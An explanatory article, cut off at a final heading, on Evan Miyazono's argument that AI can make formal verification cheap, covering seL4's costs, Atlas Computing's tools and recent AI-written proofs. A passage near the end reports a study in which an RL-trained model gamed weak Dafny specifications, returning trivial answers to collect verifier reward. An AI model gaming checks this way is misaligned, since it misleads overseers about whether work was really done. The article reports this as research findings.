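# Evan Miyazono's argument that AI can make formal verification cheap and widespread

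## What formal verification is and why it has been expensive

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Testing, the usual way to look for bugs, covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A few important pieces of software have such proofs, including an operating system kernel, a C compiler and some cryptographic libraries. Most software does not, mainly because the proofs have cost too much. Evan Miyazono, founder of the nonprofit Atlas Computing, argues that AI can lower that cost enough for formal verification to become widespread within years.

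Miyazono came to formal verification from applied physics. According to *Evan Miyazono*, a short biography from Convergent Research, where he is now a research fellow, heworked on an optical quantum memory for his doctorate at Caltech, then built the research arm and grants programme of Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin storage network. The funder Schmidt Sciences' page, also titled *Evan Miyazono*, lists the Open Agency Architecture among the projects he directed at Protocol Labs. This was David "davidad" Dalrymple's plan for making AI systems supply checkable evidence that their outputs are safe. Dalrymple later took it to ARIA, a British government research agency, as the Safeguarded AI programme.

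Atlas Computing formed in October 2023. *Announcing Atlas Computing* (Miyazono, 2024) put its funding at nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its staff were Miyazono and a software lead, Daniel Windham. Miyazono and Dalrymple had worked closely together, but Atlas Computing had taken no money from ARIA. Its plans have since widened to include founding new organisations to work on neglected problems in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the protection of AI models from theft (Miyazono, *Atlas Computing updates*, 2026).

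### Code, specification and proof

Atlas Computing's two-page briefing, *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, describes verified software as consisting of code, a formal specification and a proof that the code meets the specification. The specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what the program must do or must never do.

A very small program is enough to see how the parts fit. Take a function that receives two integers, x and y, and returns the larger. Call the result m. The specification has two clauses:

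- m ≥ x and m ≥ y
- m = x or m = y

The obvious program returns x if x ≥ y and y otherwise. The proof has two cases. Suppose x ≥ y. Then m = x, so m is at least x and, by assumption, at least y, which satisfies the first clause. The second clause holds because m = x. Now suppose x < y. Then m = y, which is greater than x and equal to y, so both clauses hold again. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so this short argument proves the program correct for infinitely many inputs.

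Without the second clause, a program that returns |x| + |y|, the sum of the two absolute values, can also be proved correct. The sum is at least x because |x| is at least x and |y| is at least zero, and it is at least y by the same argument with the letters swapped. The proof is valid, but the program is useless because it returns 8 when given 3 and 5. The second clause rules this program out, since 8 is neither 3 nor 5.

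A proof is only as good as its specification. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, says the proof shows that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" Checking that a specification matches what its writers intended is a separate job, called specification validation, and no proof about the code can do it. The missing clause in the two-integer example is easy to spot, but one in a specification hundreds of lines long may not be.

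Testing has a different weakness, in that tests can run every line of a program and still miss a bug. *seL4*, a paper on the verified operating system kernel of the same name, gives an example in C. The code computes x/y if x < y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line and take both branches without error, but the program still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1. A human tester would find that input here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having found all such inputs.

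### The checker

People are bad at checking proofs. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, mentions estimates that about a fifth of published mathematical proofs contain errors. Proofs about programs are longer and more tedious than most mathematical proofs. Verification engineers therefore work in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle in which people or AI systems write machine-checked proofs. Its core is a small program called the checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

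This arrangement matters for AI because the checker can verify a proof no matter who or what wrote it. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a blog post forecasting that AI will take formal verification mainstream, points out that a language model's made-up steps do no harm because the checker rejects them and the model tries again. He considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker.

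Lean's acceptance of a proof does not quite guarantee that the statement is true. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, described a flaw, fixed within days, that had let Lean's checker accept proofs of false statements. Some Lean proofs also use a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, so the compiler has to be correct too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch there to get Lean to accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Lean lists the extra assumption when a user asks for it, so a careful reader would have noticed. The usual defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, and slides from Lean (2026) list independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself. This helps, but the false proof behind Brossard's report also got past one of the independent checkers.

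### What a proof leaves assumed

A checked proof is about a mathematical model of a program running on a machine. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the software can fail even though the theorem is still true.

The larger-of-two function already has this problem. The argument above applies to mathematical integers, which have no size limit, but most programming languages store an integer in a fixed number of bits. The sum |x| + |y| can therefore overflow to a negative number, which fails even the weakened specification. A proof that ignored overflow would not apply to the program as it runs. The seL4 team avoided this error by modelling finite machine words explicitly.

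seL4 is a microkernel, the smallest core of an operating system, which runs with full control of the hardware, so that any bug in it can do arbitrary damage. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel does. The proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel up were all correct. Later work removed the compiler from the list on some processor types, by checking the machine code directly. The rest of the list, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, includes hardware that nobody has tampered with and attached devices that do not write over the kernel's memory. The separate proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels, through which an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

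A test from April 2026 gives some idea of how much these gaps matter in practice. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and had proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A verification researcher then had another AI agent attack it, and described the outcome in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. In more than 105 million runs on hostile or malformed input, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, which is an impressive record for code of this kind. It did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code on which every Lean program depends. The other allowed it to crash the part of the library that reads archive files.

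### What seL4 cost

The best-documented price for all this is seL4's. As Kleppmann gives the figures, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. Dividing through gives 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At about 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is 4,400 days, or half a person-day per line. (The proof actually covers 7,500 of the lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, so the effort per verified line was slightly higher.)

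At the same rate, a program of 100,000 lines would need about 230 person-years of proof. Even that may be too low. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's leaders, wrote in a 2016 blog post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, that effort grows roughly with the square of program size, which would raise the estimate to about 2,600 person-years.

The figure is much lower in Atlas's briefing, where verified code in one project cost "roughly twice" as much as a comparable unverified system. The briefing cites a recording of Heiser's talk, *seL4 is free* (2015), so the project is seL4 again. In the slides, *seL4 is Free!* (2015), Heiser put the cost at $400 per line for seL4 and $200 for Pistachio, an earlier microkernel with no proof.

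Half a day of proof per line and a mere doubling of cost can both be true of one kernel because they measure different things. Kleppmann's figure is the proof effort alone, in absolute terms. Atlas's is a ratio between total costs, and a ratio depends on what goes underneath. The fullest accounts come from Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, who put the kernel itself at 2.2 person-years and the proof at 20.5. With their figures and Heiser's, several ratios are possible:

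| Comparison | Verified | Unverified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 with its proof, against seL4's code alone | 22.7 person-years | 2.2 person-years | about 10 |
| seL4 with its proof, against Pistachio | 22.7 person-years | about 6 person-years | about 4 |
| Heiser's prices per line, seL4 against Pistachio | $400 | $200 | 2 |
| A similar new kernel with its proof, against a standard estimate for unverified code | 8 person-years | 4 person-years | 2 |

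Microkernels take a lot of work to write even without a proof, which keeps the ratio to Pistachio low. The seL4 team wrote its code unusually fast, which raises the first ratio.

The last row is a forecast. About 9 of the 20.5 person-years went into reusable tools, libraries and proof automation, and Klein and colleagues expected that a similar kernel would need only 6 person-years of proof and 2 of development. They compared this total with a program's estimate based on the number of lines of code. The repeat would still take nearly four times the 2.2 person-years that seL4's code actually took.

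"Roughly twice" is a fair report of Heiser's slide, but it is at the favourable end of the range, and a team starting without the tools should expect a figure nearer the top of the table. The comparison also depends on the kind of unverified software. seL4 was cheap compared with other high-assurance code, which is heavily certified but has no proof, and which Heiser priced at $1,000 per line.

### Where the effort went

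Little of the effort went into the specification. Klein and colleagues put the abstract specification at about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proofs specific to seL4. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes to the specification, partly to fix mistakes and partly to make the proof easier.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, every backward link in a list must point to the right element. Invariants take a lot of work because the team has to show that no operation in the kernel breaks them, including, in this example, operations that have nothing to do with lists. In the first and larger stage of the proof, invariants took 80% of the effort.

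Proofs also make it hard to predict how much work a change will take. A simple new system call took a day to design and implement and less than a week to re-verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions that many proofs relied on, and repairing those proofs took about a person-year. For software that changes every week, this unpredictability may be a worse obstacle than the effort of the initial verification.

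Few people can do such work. Kleppmann makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of this kind. Wayne says they need to know mathematics, computer science, the field the program serves, the program itself and the quirks of the particular proof assistant.

Better tools had begun to reduce the effort before language models arrived. Wayne recounts that researchers on Microsoft's IronFleet project wrote and verified 5,000 lines of Dafny in 3.7 person-years, with automated solvers filling in many of the steps. That is 0.74 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 2.3 for the seL4 proof, including the work on tools. Heiser's group designed a language, Cogent, that generates C code together with part of the proof, which reduced the effort to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines for two file system functions. Heiser warned against drawing strong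 conclusions from such small pieces of code.

Among other benefits, verifying seL4 exposed 144 bugs in its C code, after testing and early use had found 16. That may well be worth 20 person-years of work for a kernel inside an aircraft. For most software, Kleppmann argues, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the bugs' cost, so developers have had little reason to pay for proofs.

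## Miyazono's case and the tools Atlas Computing planned

Miyazono argues that AI changes both sides of this calculation, since it makes insecure software more dangerous and proofs cheaper. The briefing that Atlas Computing wrote in early 2024 puts the case in roughly these steps:

1. The software behind power plants, cars and pacemakers is already vulnerable, and AI will make it easier to attack.
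2. AI is also speeding up the writing of code, without making the code secure.
3. Formal verification gives the strongest assurance of security, but it costs too much for most software and needs scarce specialists.
4. AI can do much of the specialists' work.
5. Formal verification could therefore become widespread "in years not decades", which would shift the advantage strongly to defenders.

An AI system that finds a flaw may be able to write a patch and an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) at the same time. The main worry about attacks is that an attacker can use the exploit immediately, while the patch has to reach every affected machine. Even before AI can do this, Atlas expected it to make hacking skills easier to acquire. Operators also have to install verified software, so verification helps most if it happens before release.

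The evidence about code came from studies of early AI assistants. In one experiment, GitHub's Copilot cut the time needed for a programming project by 55%. In a 2022 study, people with an AI assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" than people without one. Atlas claimed only that nothing guaranteed an improvement.

Most of the argument depends on AI doing the specialists' work, but the briefing only proposes tools for this and reports no results. The talk summary in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) claims only that automation and AI "could soon bridge this skill gap". In the briefing, Atlas goes further and suggests that new tools may show that code with a specification and a proof need not cost more than code alone, but it gives no estimate of the cost.

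Miyazono's account of the main obstacle has shifted somewhat. In February 2024, when he had already found supporters at Amazon's cloud division, the research institute SRI and several US government agencies, he wrote that the "main limit sounds like a talent bottleneck". The briefing lists funding, talent and job opportunities as obstacles. Atlas proposed to address these by educating policymakers, inspiring students and coaching researchers to found companies.

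But specification was already part of the plan. In its founding announcement, Atlas Computing said it had to "radically simplify use of existing specification languages" before anyone could specify safety properties of the wider world. From 2025 Miyazono's software projects centred on writing and validating specifications, and that summer he spoke at the AI for Good conference about the need for specifications. He does not call specification the bottleneck in any of these writings, and in the talk summary published in February 2025, the obstacle is still the shortage of specialists.

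### The specification-first workflow

In the workflow that Atlas proposed, people decide what the software must do, and machines write the code and prove that it complies. The function that returns the larger of two integers is enough to show the steps:

1. A user describes the program in ordinary language, or supplies old code, and an AI system drafts a formal specification. "Return the larger of two integers" might become the single clause m ≥ x and m ≥ y.
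2. The user questions the draft with non-learned tools, meaning conventional programs that follow written rules, unlike models trained on data. Such a tool could report that the draft allows an answer of 8 for the inputs 3 and 5, and the user would then add the missing second clause.
3. A separate AI system generates a program, along with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A checker verifies the proof automatically.
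5. When something that the program depends on changes, such as a library, the AI system writes new code from the old specification and proves it correct again.

Non-learned tools are a good choice for the questioning because a language model that misinterpreted the request while drafting may repeat the mistake while reviewing. A rule-based tool shows what the formulas allow, regardless of what anyone meant by them. A person still has to recognize that 8 is wrong, so a lot depends on whether the tool shows that person the right cases.

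On a speaker page for the Foresight Institute, Miyazono wrote that he would "love to see a great UI/UX for developing formal specifications". He also asked, without answering, whether software could sort the states a program can reach into labelled clusters that separate intended from unintended behaviour. A reviewer could then judge a handful of clusters, which may be easier than reading pages of formulas.

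Regenerating the code would also help with the unpredictable proof repairs the seL4 team faced after changes, because unpredictability matters much less if machines do the repairs. But this only helps with changes that don't alter the specification, since a new feature needs a new specification that somebody has to review.

Atlas compared its approach with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges outputs against written principles. These principles are so nuanced that only a language model can apply them. A formal specification covers less, but a conventional program can enforce it, so Atlas proposed using specifications to set an objective minimum standard alongside existing methods.

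In August 2025, an update from Atlas Computing linked to a blog post in which Miyazono imagined a workflow where "engineers may never actually see code". This would save a lot of work, but engineers would depend entirely on the specification. If it does not mention speed, or what the program may write to its log files, nobody will notice a fault in either until testing or use exposes it.

### The roadmap with the Topos Institute

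Atlas wrote its plan for the tools with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research nonprofit. Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work. In July 2024 Miyazono announced a soft launch of the resulting report on AI-powered tools for formal methods practitioners. Atlas's briefing had already named four kinds of tool that it wanted people to build:

- tools that turn ordinary language into specifications, for software at first and eventually for other engineered systems
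- tools that help people understand, compare and improve specifications and find edge cases in them
- tools that synthesise programs from specifications with little or no human input
- tools that supply proofs, or other objective evidence, that the programs meet their specifications

Half of this list is about getting the specification right, even though Miyazono was describing talent as the main limit at the time.

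In the talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin described the roadmap as a set of concrete projects and showed simple demonstrations of what language models could do without special preparation. This was a more modest starting point than that of the briefing, in which Atlas had called for a different AI architecture that produces verified output, rather than more capable language models. Atlas hoped that cheap and useful tools of this kind would draw research away from riskier general systems.

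Lin wanted to change how the models write code. A language model normally produces a program token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and any proof comes afterwards. Lin preferred correct-by-construction synthesis, in which the system works from the specification towards the program in steps that preserve correctness. For the larger-of-two function, it might first split the problem into the cases x ≥ y and x < y, then find an answer that satisfies the specification in each. Joining the two answers gives both the program and its proof. If this method fails, it fails at a particular step, whereas a program written before its proof may turn out to be impossible to prove correct.

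By September 2024, *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024) was stressing "the collaborative construction of formal specifications, implementations and proofs". This seems more realistic than having people finish the specification before anything else starts. The seL4 team, for example, kept changing its specification while working on the proof.

Atlas's plan addressed a complaint from people working on guaranteed-safe AI, an approach in which people accept an AI system's output only with checkable evidence that it meets a stated safety specification. Dougherty (2024) wrote in *july 2024 welcome edition*, an issue of a newsletter on the field, that the field's position papers needed a roadmap, ideally with estimates of how many people each part would take, and thanked Atlas for producing one. Dougherty knew of the roadmap from a talk by Miyazono and expected the document soon.

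Atlas then signed a new contract with Topos under which Lin and Atlas's software lead, Daniel Windham, would build prototypes of some of the roadmap's tools by the end of 2024. It also hired a product lead to make sure the tools solved real users' problems.

### The specification editor

Schmidt Sciences gave the largest prototype its own grant. According to *Daniel Windham*, the funder's page on one of the two grantees, Atlas would build an AI tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications for code, and to help test the accuracy of AI systems that write the code. The grant was probably one of the 27 in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), which average about $370,000 each.

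In March 2025 Miyazono reported that the team would start with ordinary-language descriptions of cryptography. That was a sensible choice, because cryptographic standards are already fairly exact and mistakes in cryptographic code can do serious damage. He hoped to try the same framework later on other kinds of policy. Atlas hired Jason Gross, a formal verification researcher, for the ten months of the grant.

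The plan changed within weeks. In April Miyazono wrote that Gross had left early to pursue "moonshot" projects in autoformalization, which means using software to translate ordinary language or existing documents into a formal language. Alexandre Rademaker joined part-time to work on the editor, which Atlas called the Formal Spec IDE (an IDE is a program for writing and debugging code). Lin, who had left Topos by then, also briefly returned part-time.

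Atlas was now collaborating on the project with the Beneficial AI Foundation, another nonprofit. Atlas would generate specifications and validate them, which a proof checker cannot do, and the foundation would verify that code met them.

Atlas was sending Schmidt Sciences monthly reports on the editor that spring, but Miyazono did not mention the editor in his November 2025 update or the one before it.

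### CSLib and Boole

A specification depends on definitions of the things it describes. Specifying a network protocol in Lean, for example, requires first defining what states the protocol can be in and which messages change its state. Mathematicians working in Lean share a large library of definitions, Mathlib, but computer scientists have had much less to draw on.

CSLib, an open-source library of computer science for Lean, is an attempt to fill the gap (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, *CSLib*, 2026). The paper's eight authors include Rademaker, who listed Atlas as one of his affiliations and is one of the library's two technical leads. Most of the others come from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the Lean project and universities, and nobody from Atlas sits on the steering committee, so the library is a joint effort rather than an Atlas product.

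The authors' reasons are similar to Miyazono's. They expect AI to make vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, and to write more of the world's code, sometimes introducing new errors. They also argue that AI provers are "bottlenecked" by the definitions available in a proof assistant.

Their merge sort example shows what the library's specifications look like. The correctness theorem has two clauses: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the items in the input. Without the second clause, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification. Another theorem limits the running time to at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons for n items, or 24 for eight items. To make this provable, the programmer marks each comparison in the code, and every mark adds one to a running count. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could put the marks in the wrong places,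 in which case the theorem would apply to the wrong count.

The other half of the project deals with ordinary code. Most programmers write in languages such as Python, C++ or Rust, and few use Lean, so Barrett and colleagues designed Boole, an intermediate language that looks like pseudocode. Translators would turn everyday code into Boole. Another tool would turn the Boole program and its specification into verification conditions, mathematical statements that together imply that the program is correct, and Lean would check proofs of them.

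In the paper's example, a loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, where n is at least zero. It keeps a counter i and a running total, both of which start at zero. The programmer supplies an invariant: i ≤ n, and the total equals i(i − 1)/2. The verification conditions come down to three arguments:

- The invariant holds at the start, because i and the total are both zero and n is not negative.
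- Each pass preserves it. The loop adds i to the total, and i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the right total for i + 1. The loop only runs while i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n.
- When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n, and the invariant has kept it from exceeding n. So i = n, and the total is n(n − 1)/2.

An automated solver proved all of this, and Lean replayed the solver's proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the solver. But the programmer still had to write the invariant, and invariants were the most laborious part of seL4's proof.

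Barrett and colleagues were careful to separate what existed in February 2026 from what they hoped for:

| | In place, February 2026 | Planned by the end of 2026 | Planned by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Several automata models, a linear logic, a few sorting and searching algorithms | Many of the algorithms in a typical undergraduate course, and most of the models of computation | Complexity theory, concurrency, quantum algorithms |
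| Boole | A first version and a prototype generator of verification conditions | Robust tools, and a sizeable set of elementary algorithms with proofs | Support for low-level code, and one substantial real-world system verified end to end |

The translators from mainstream languages had not yet been built, and volunteers were invited to build them. Aeneas, an existing project that translates a large part of Rust into Lean and other proof assistants, was suggested as a model. Until such translators exist, Boole is useful mainly for programs written in Boole.

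CSLib is more cautious about AI than Miyazono, who imagines engineers never seeing code. AI tools may only advise, and people review every definition and proof before it enters the library. This caution makes sense because a mistake in a shared definition would carry over into every specification that uses it.

Rademaker has also begun to port s2n-bignum, Amazon's verified library for arithmetic on the very large integers used in cryptography, from HOL Light, an older proof assistant, to Lean. According to Reservoir's *Bignum-Lean*, the project's page in Lean's package index, two of twelve phases were complete, enough to verify a program of two machine instructions and to prove longer programs in sequential pieces. Branches, memory access, loops and the large-integer operations were still planned. Reservoir's *bignum* (2025) dates the package's two releases to December 2025 and April 2026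 and lists CSLib as a dependency. The port works directly with machine instructions, and its description does not mention Boole.

### From building tools to founding organisations

By the time CSLib appeared, Atlas had changed direction. In August 2025 Miyazono announced that he had become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organisations. Each is a team that builds a scientific tool or resource too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. He said his work on formal verification, and on hardware for governing AI, made "more sense at the scale" of such an organisation. Both efforts would continue, largely through Convergent Research.

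This left Atlas free to adopt a new strategy of listing important, neglected problems related to powerful AI, along with possible solutions and the skills they need, so that small groups of specialists could start work on them. A solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a policy or a project inside an AI laboratory. In November Miyazono published a list of opportunities for new organisations, and by February 2026 was raising money and recruiting "field strategists" to help create them.

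In the podcast interview *Mapping Civilization's Resilience Gaps w/ Dr. Evan Miyazono*, Haimes described this as a move away from formal methods research. Atlas Computing still held a conference on formal methods and AI in 2025, and it listed another for June 2026 on its fundraising page.

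## Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Miyazono stopped short of calling specification the bottleneck, but others have since done so. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately, now that AI does much of the proving. Both write for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they stand to gain commercially if proofs alone are not enough.

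Specification can be the bottleneck now only if proofs take much less work than they used to. On seL4, the proofs specific to the kernel took about 33 times as much work as the specification, so the work of proof would have to fall by that factor before the specification became the larger job.

### How cheap proof has become

In mathematics, the drop looks at least that large. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its AI model Claude produced the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days in 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Anthropic showed the result,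 said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Claude agents working in parallel wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them.

The Fermat proof has 65 times as many lines as seL4's original proof. But mathematicians had already published the argument, and the statement to be proved fit on one line. Nobody has written out why a typical program works, and a full statement of what it should do may take hundreds of lines.

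The measured gains for software are more modest. Slides from Lean describe how the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a blockchain programming language. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days, four or five times faster than the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself. With the same speedup, proving seL4 correct would still have taken far more work than specifying it. Sergey used models from before the Fermat run, though, so the speedup may be greater now.

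### Proofs about deployed software

Microsoft has got furthest in making proof part of ordinary development. Its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces complete proofs for two algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM, in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. SHA-3 is a standard way of computing a file's fingerprint, and ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already run the verified code.

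The work goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents help translate the published standard into a Lean specification that follows the standard's text loop by loop, so that a reviewer can compare them side by side.
2. Engineers run the specification on official test vectors, which are inputs with known outputs, to catch mistakes in the translation.
3. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, exactly as the programmers wrote it.
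4. Agents write proofs that the code and the specification agree on every permitted input, and Lean checks them.

People review the specification and the main theorems. Microsoft says this approach can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but gives no figure.

The largest result so far is for Signal, the protocol that protects messages in the Signal app and WhatsApp. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's reference software at the level of machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to a press report quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, the project took four weeks. To check the system, the researchers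 ran it on old versions of Signal with known flaws, and it found the flaws.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the rest of the library. The proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and a description of what each processor instruction does, and Lean cannot check that these are correct. That is about three times the length of seL4's C code. Human experts reviewed all the security specifications. So people's work in this project had largely moved to specification, as Tolmach and Klaus would predict.

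A harder test is whether AI can verify old C code that wasn't written with proof in mind. In *High Voltage*, the formal methods company Galois describes its attempt with the AI company Math, Inc. to do this for WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. They want to prove that WireGuard's handshake, the roughly 1,200 lines in the Linux kernel through which two machines agree on keys, follows the protocol and makes no memory errors. At seL4's rate this would take nearly three person-years, but they hope to do it in days or weeks. Galois promised either a proof or a detailed account of what prevented one. Neither company appears to have published a result yet.

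Most of these projects are in cryptography, where somebody had already written down what the software should do. They are good evidence that proofs now take little effort when a clear standard exists, but they provide little evidence about software without one.

### How specifications go wrong

A specification can be wrong even when the standard it is based on is clear. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form. To decompress a number y stored in d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Integer division discards the remainder, so the usual way to round is to add half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing.

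Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports that the specification in libcrux, another cryptographic library, added 1664 instead, although the Rust code had the correct formula. That constant is right for compression, which divides by 3329, and the specification's author seems to have copied it from there. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gave (0 + 1664)/2 = 832, when the answer should be (0 + 1)/2, rounded down to 0.

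Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with CE Labs, which makes libcrux. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' libraries. By its account, CE Labs then blocked it on GitHub and accused it of acting in bad faith. CE Labs replied in a blog post, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and attributed the two flaws it discussed to a fallback routine and an unverified wrapper. Symbolic Software later offered the report about the constant as a rebuttal. The quarrel matters little for this error because anyone can check the arithmetic.

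Symbolic Software is less convincing when it says that finishing CE Labs' proofs would have shown the code to be correct against a wrong definition. The code and the specification gave different answers, so no such proof could have succeeded, and trying to write one would have exposed the mistake. The mistake survived because the build system accepted the connecting proof without checking it. Running the specification on a single zero, as Microsoft runs its own on test vectors, would also have caught it.

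Errors that make a proof easier are more dangerous, because the checker still accepts the proof. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark of AI translation into Lean. The source text deliberately included the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The AI system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

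Training can teach a model to look for such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a small language model when Dafny's verifier accepted its programs. The average reward on held-out problems, which included partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan read a sample of the output and found much of it useless. For a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the answer be at least zero, and the model learned to return 0. In another task, the specification contained a function that computed the required area, ab − a − b + 1, and the model simply called it.

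Unlike the useless cowbell program, the area program is correct and would satisfy a customer who had asked for it. It is a problem only for someone trying to train a model to work out algorithms. Tan inspected only five problems at each checkpoint, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from either trick.

Tan then used another AI model to score a wider set of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications looked faithful and whose solutions were not trivial. Training on these raised the reward to 24.7% before it fell back to 9.7%. A later run reached 31.1%, but it used a larger model, feedback from the verifier and up to four attempts at each problem, so the figures do not show how much the feedback helped. The filter also removed easy tasks, so not all the rejected tasks had bad specifications. Even so, a verifier's pass rate means little until somebody has checked the specifications.

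### Can AI write and check specifications?

A failed proof produces an error message that an AI system can learn from. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Type-checking* that specifications have no equivalent, because no tool can determine for certain whether a specification captures what the user wanted. The next best thing is to test the specification on examples.

Ye, Yang and colleagues built a system called VeriSpecGen to do this (*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, 2026). Suppose the task is to find the most frequent element in a list. A language model first splits the description into separate requirements: the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often, and a tie must go to a particular element. It then writes tests for each requirement, including wrong answers that the specification should reject. For the list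 [1, 2], where both elements occur once, the tie-breaking rule makes 2 a wrong answer. If the draft specification accepts 2, the system traces the failure to the tie-breaking rule and rewrites only that clause. The same kind of test would catch the missing clause in the larger-of-two-integers example.

With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on VERINA, a benchmark of small programming tasks, failing about one task in seven. Across several models, it beat simpler methods by up to 31.8 points. The tests get their expected answers by running a reference program. If no such program exists, a language model writes one, and it may contain the same misreading of the request as the specification, in which case the tests would miss the error.

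*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that works on a much larger scale and starts from existing systems such as databases. AI agents read the code, its documentation and old bug reports, then write invariants and a simplified model of the system in TLA+, a specification language suited to systems where many things happen at once. Specula records what the real system does and checks that the model allows it, which catches models that leave out real behaviour. A separate program, a model checker, explores the states that the model can reach and looks for any that break an invariant. This makes it hard for an agent to pass by writing a model that allows everything. Whenever an invariant fails, Specula tries to reproduce the failure in the real code.

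Cheng and colleagues found 249 bugs in 48 systems this way. They had reported 89, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. This is impressive, given that the group's earlier specifications of such systems took experts months. But a model checker often explores only part of a large system's possible behaviour, so these results don't prove the systems correct.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to know what a system is meant to do. In the textbook version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of a database in step, an entry is committed only once most of the machines have it in permanent storage. MongoDB can be set to commit faster, once most of them have it in memory. Specula worked out from the project's revision history that this was deliberate and wrote a weaker invariant, whereas an agent relying on the textbook would have reported a bug. But relying on a project's history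 can also lead an agent to mistake an old error for a design decision.

VeriSpecGen and Specula compare a specification with a program, but in Miyazono's workflow the program does not exist yet, so the missing information has to come from the user. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) tests having an AI agent ask questions before anyone writes any Lean. Among the specifications that compiled, results were better with the questions in six of eight conditions, so asking questions probably helps somewhat. Atlas's specification editor was meant to address the same problem.

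### When a specification is easier to read than the code

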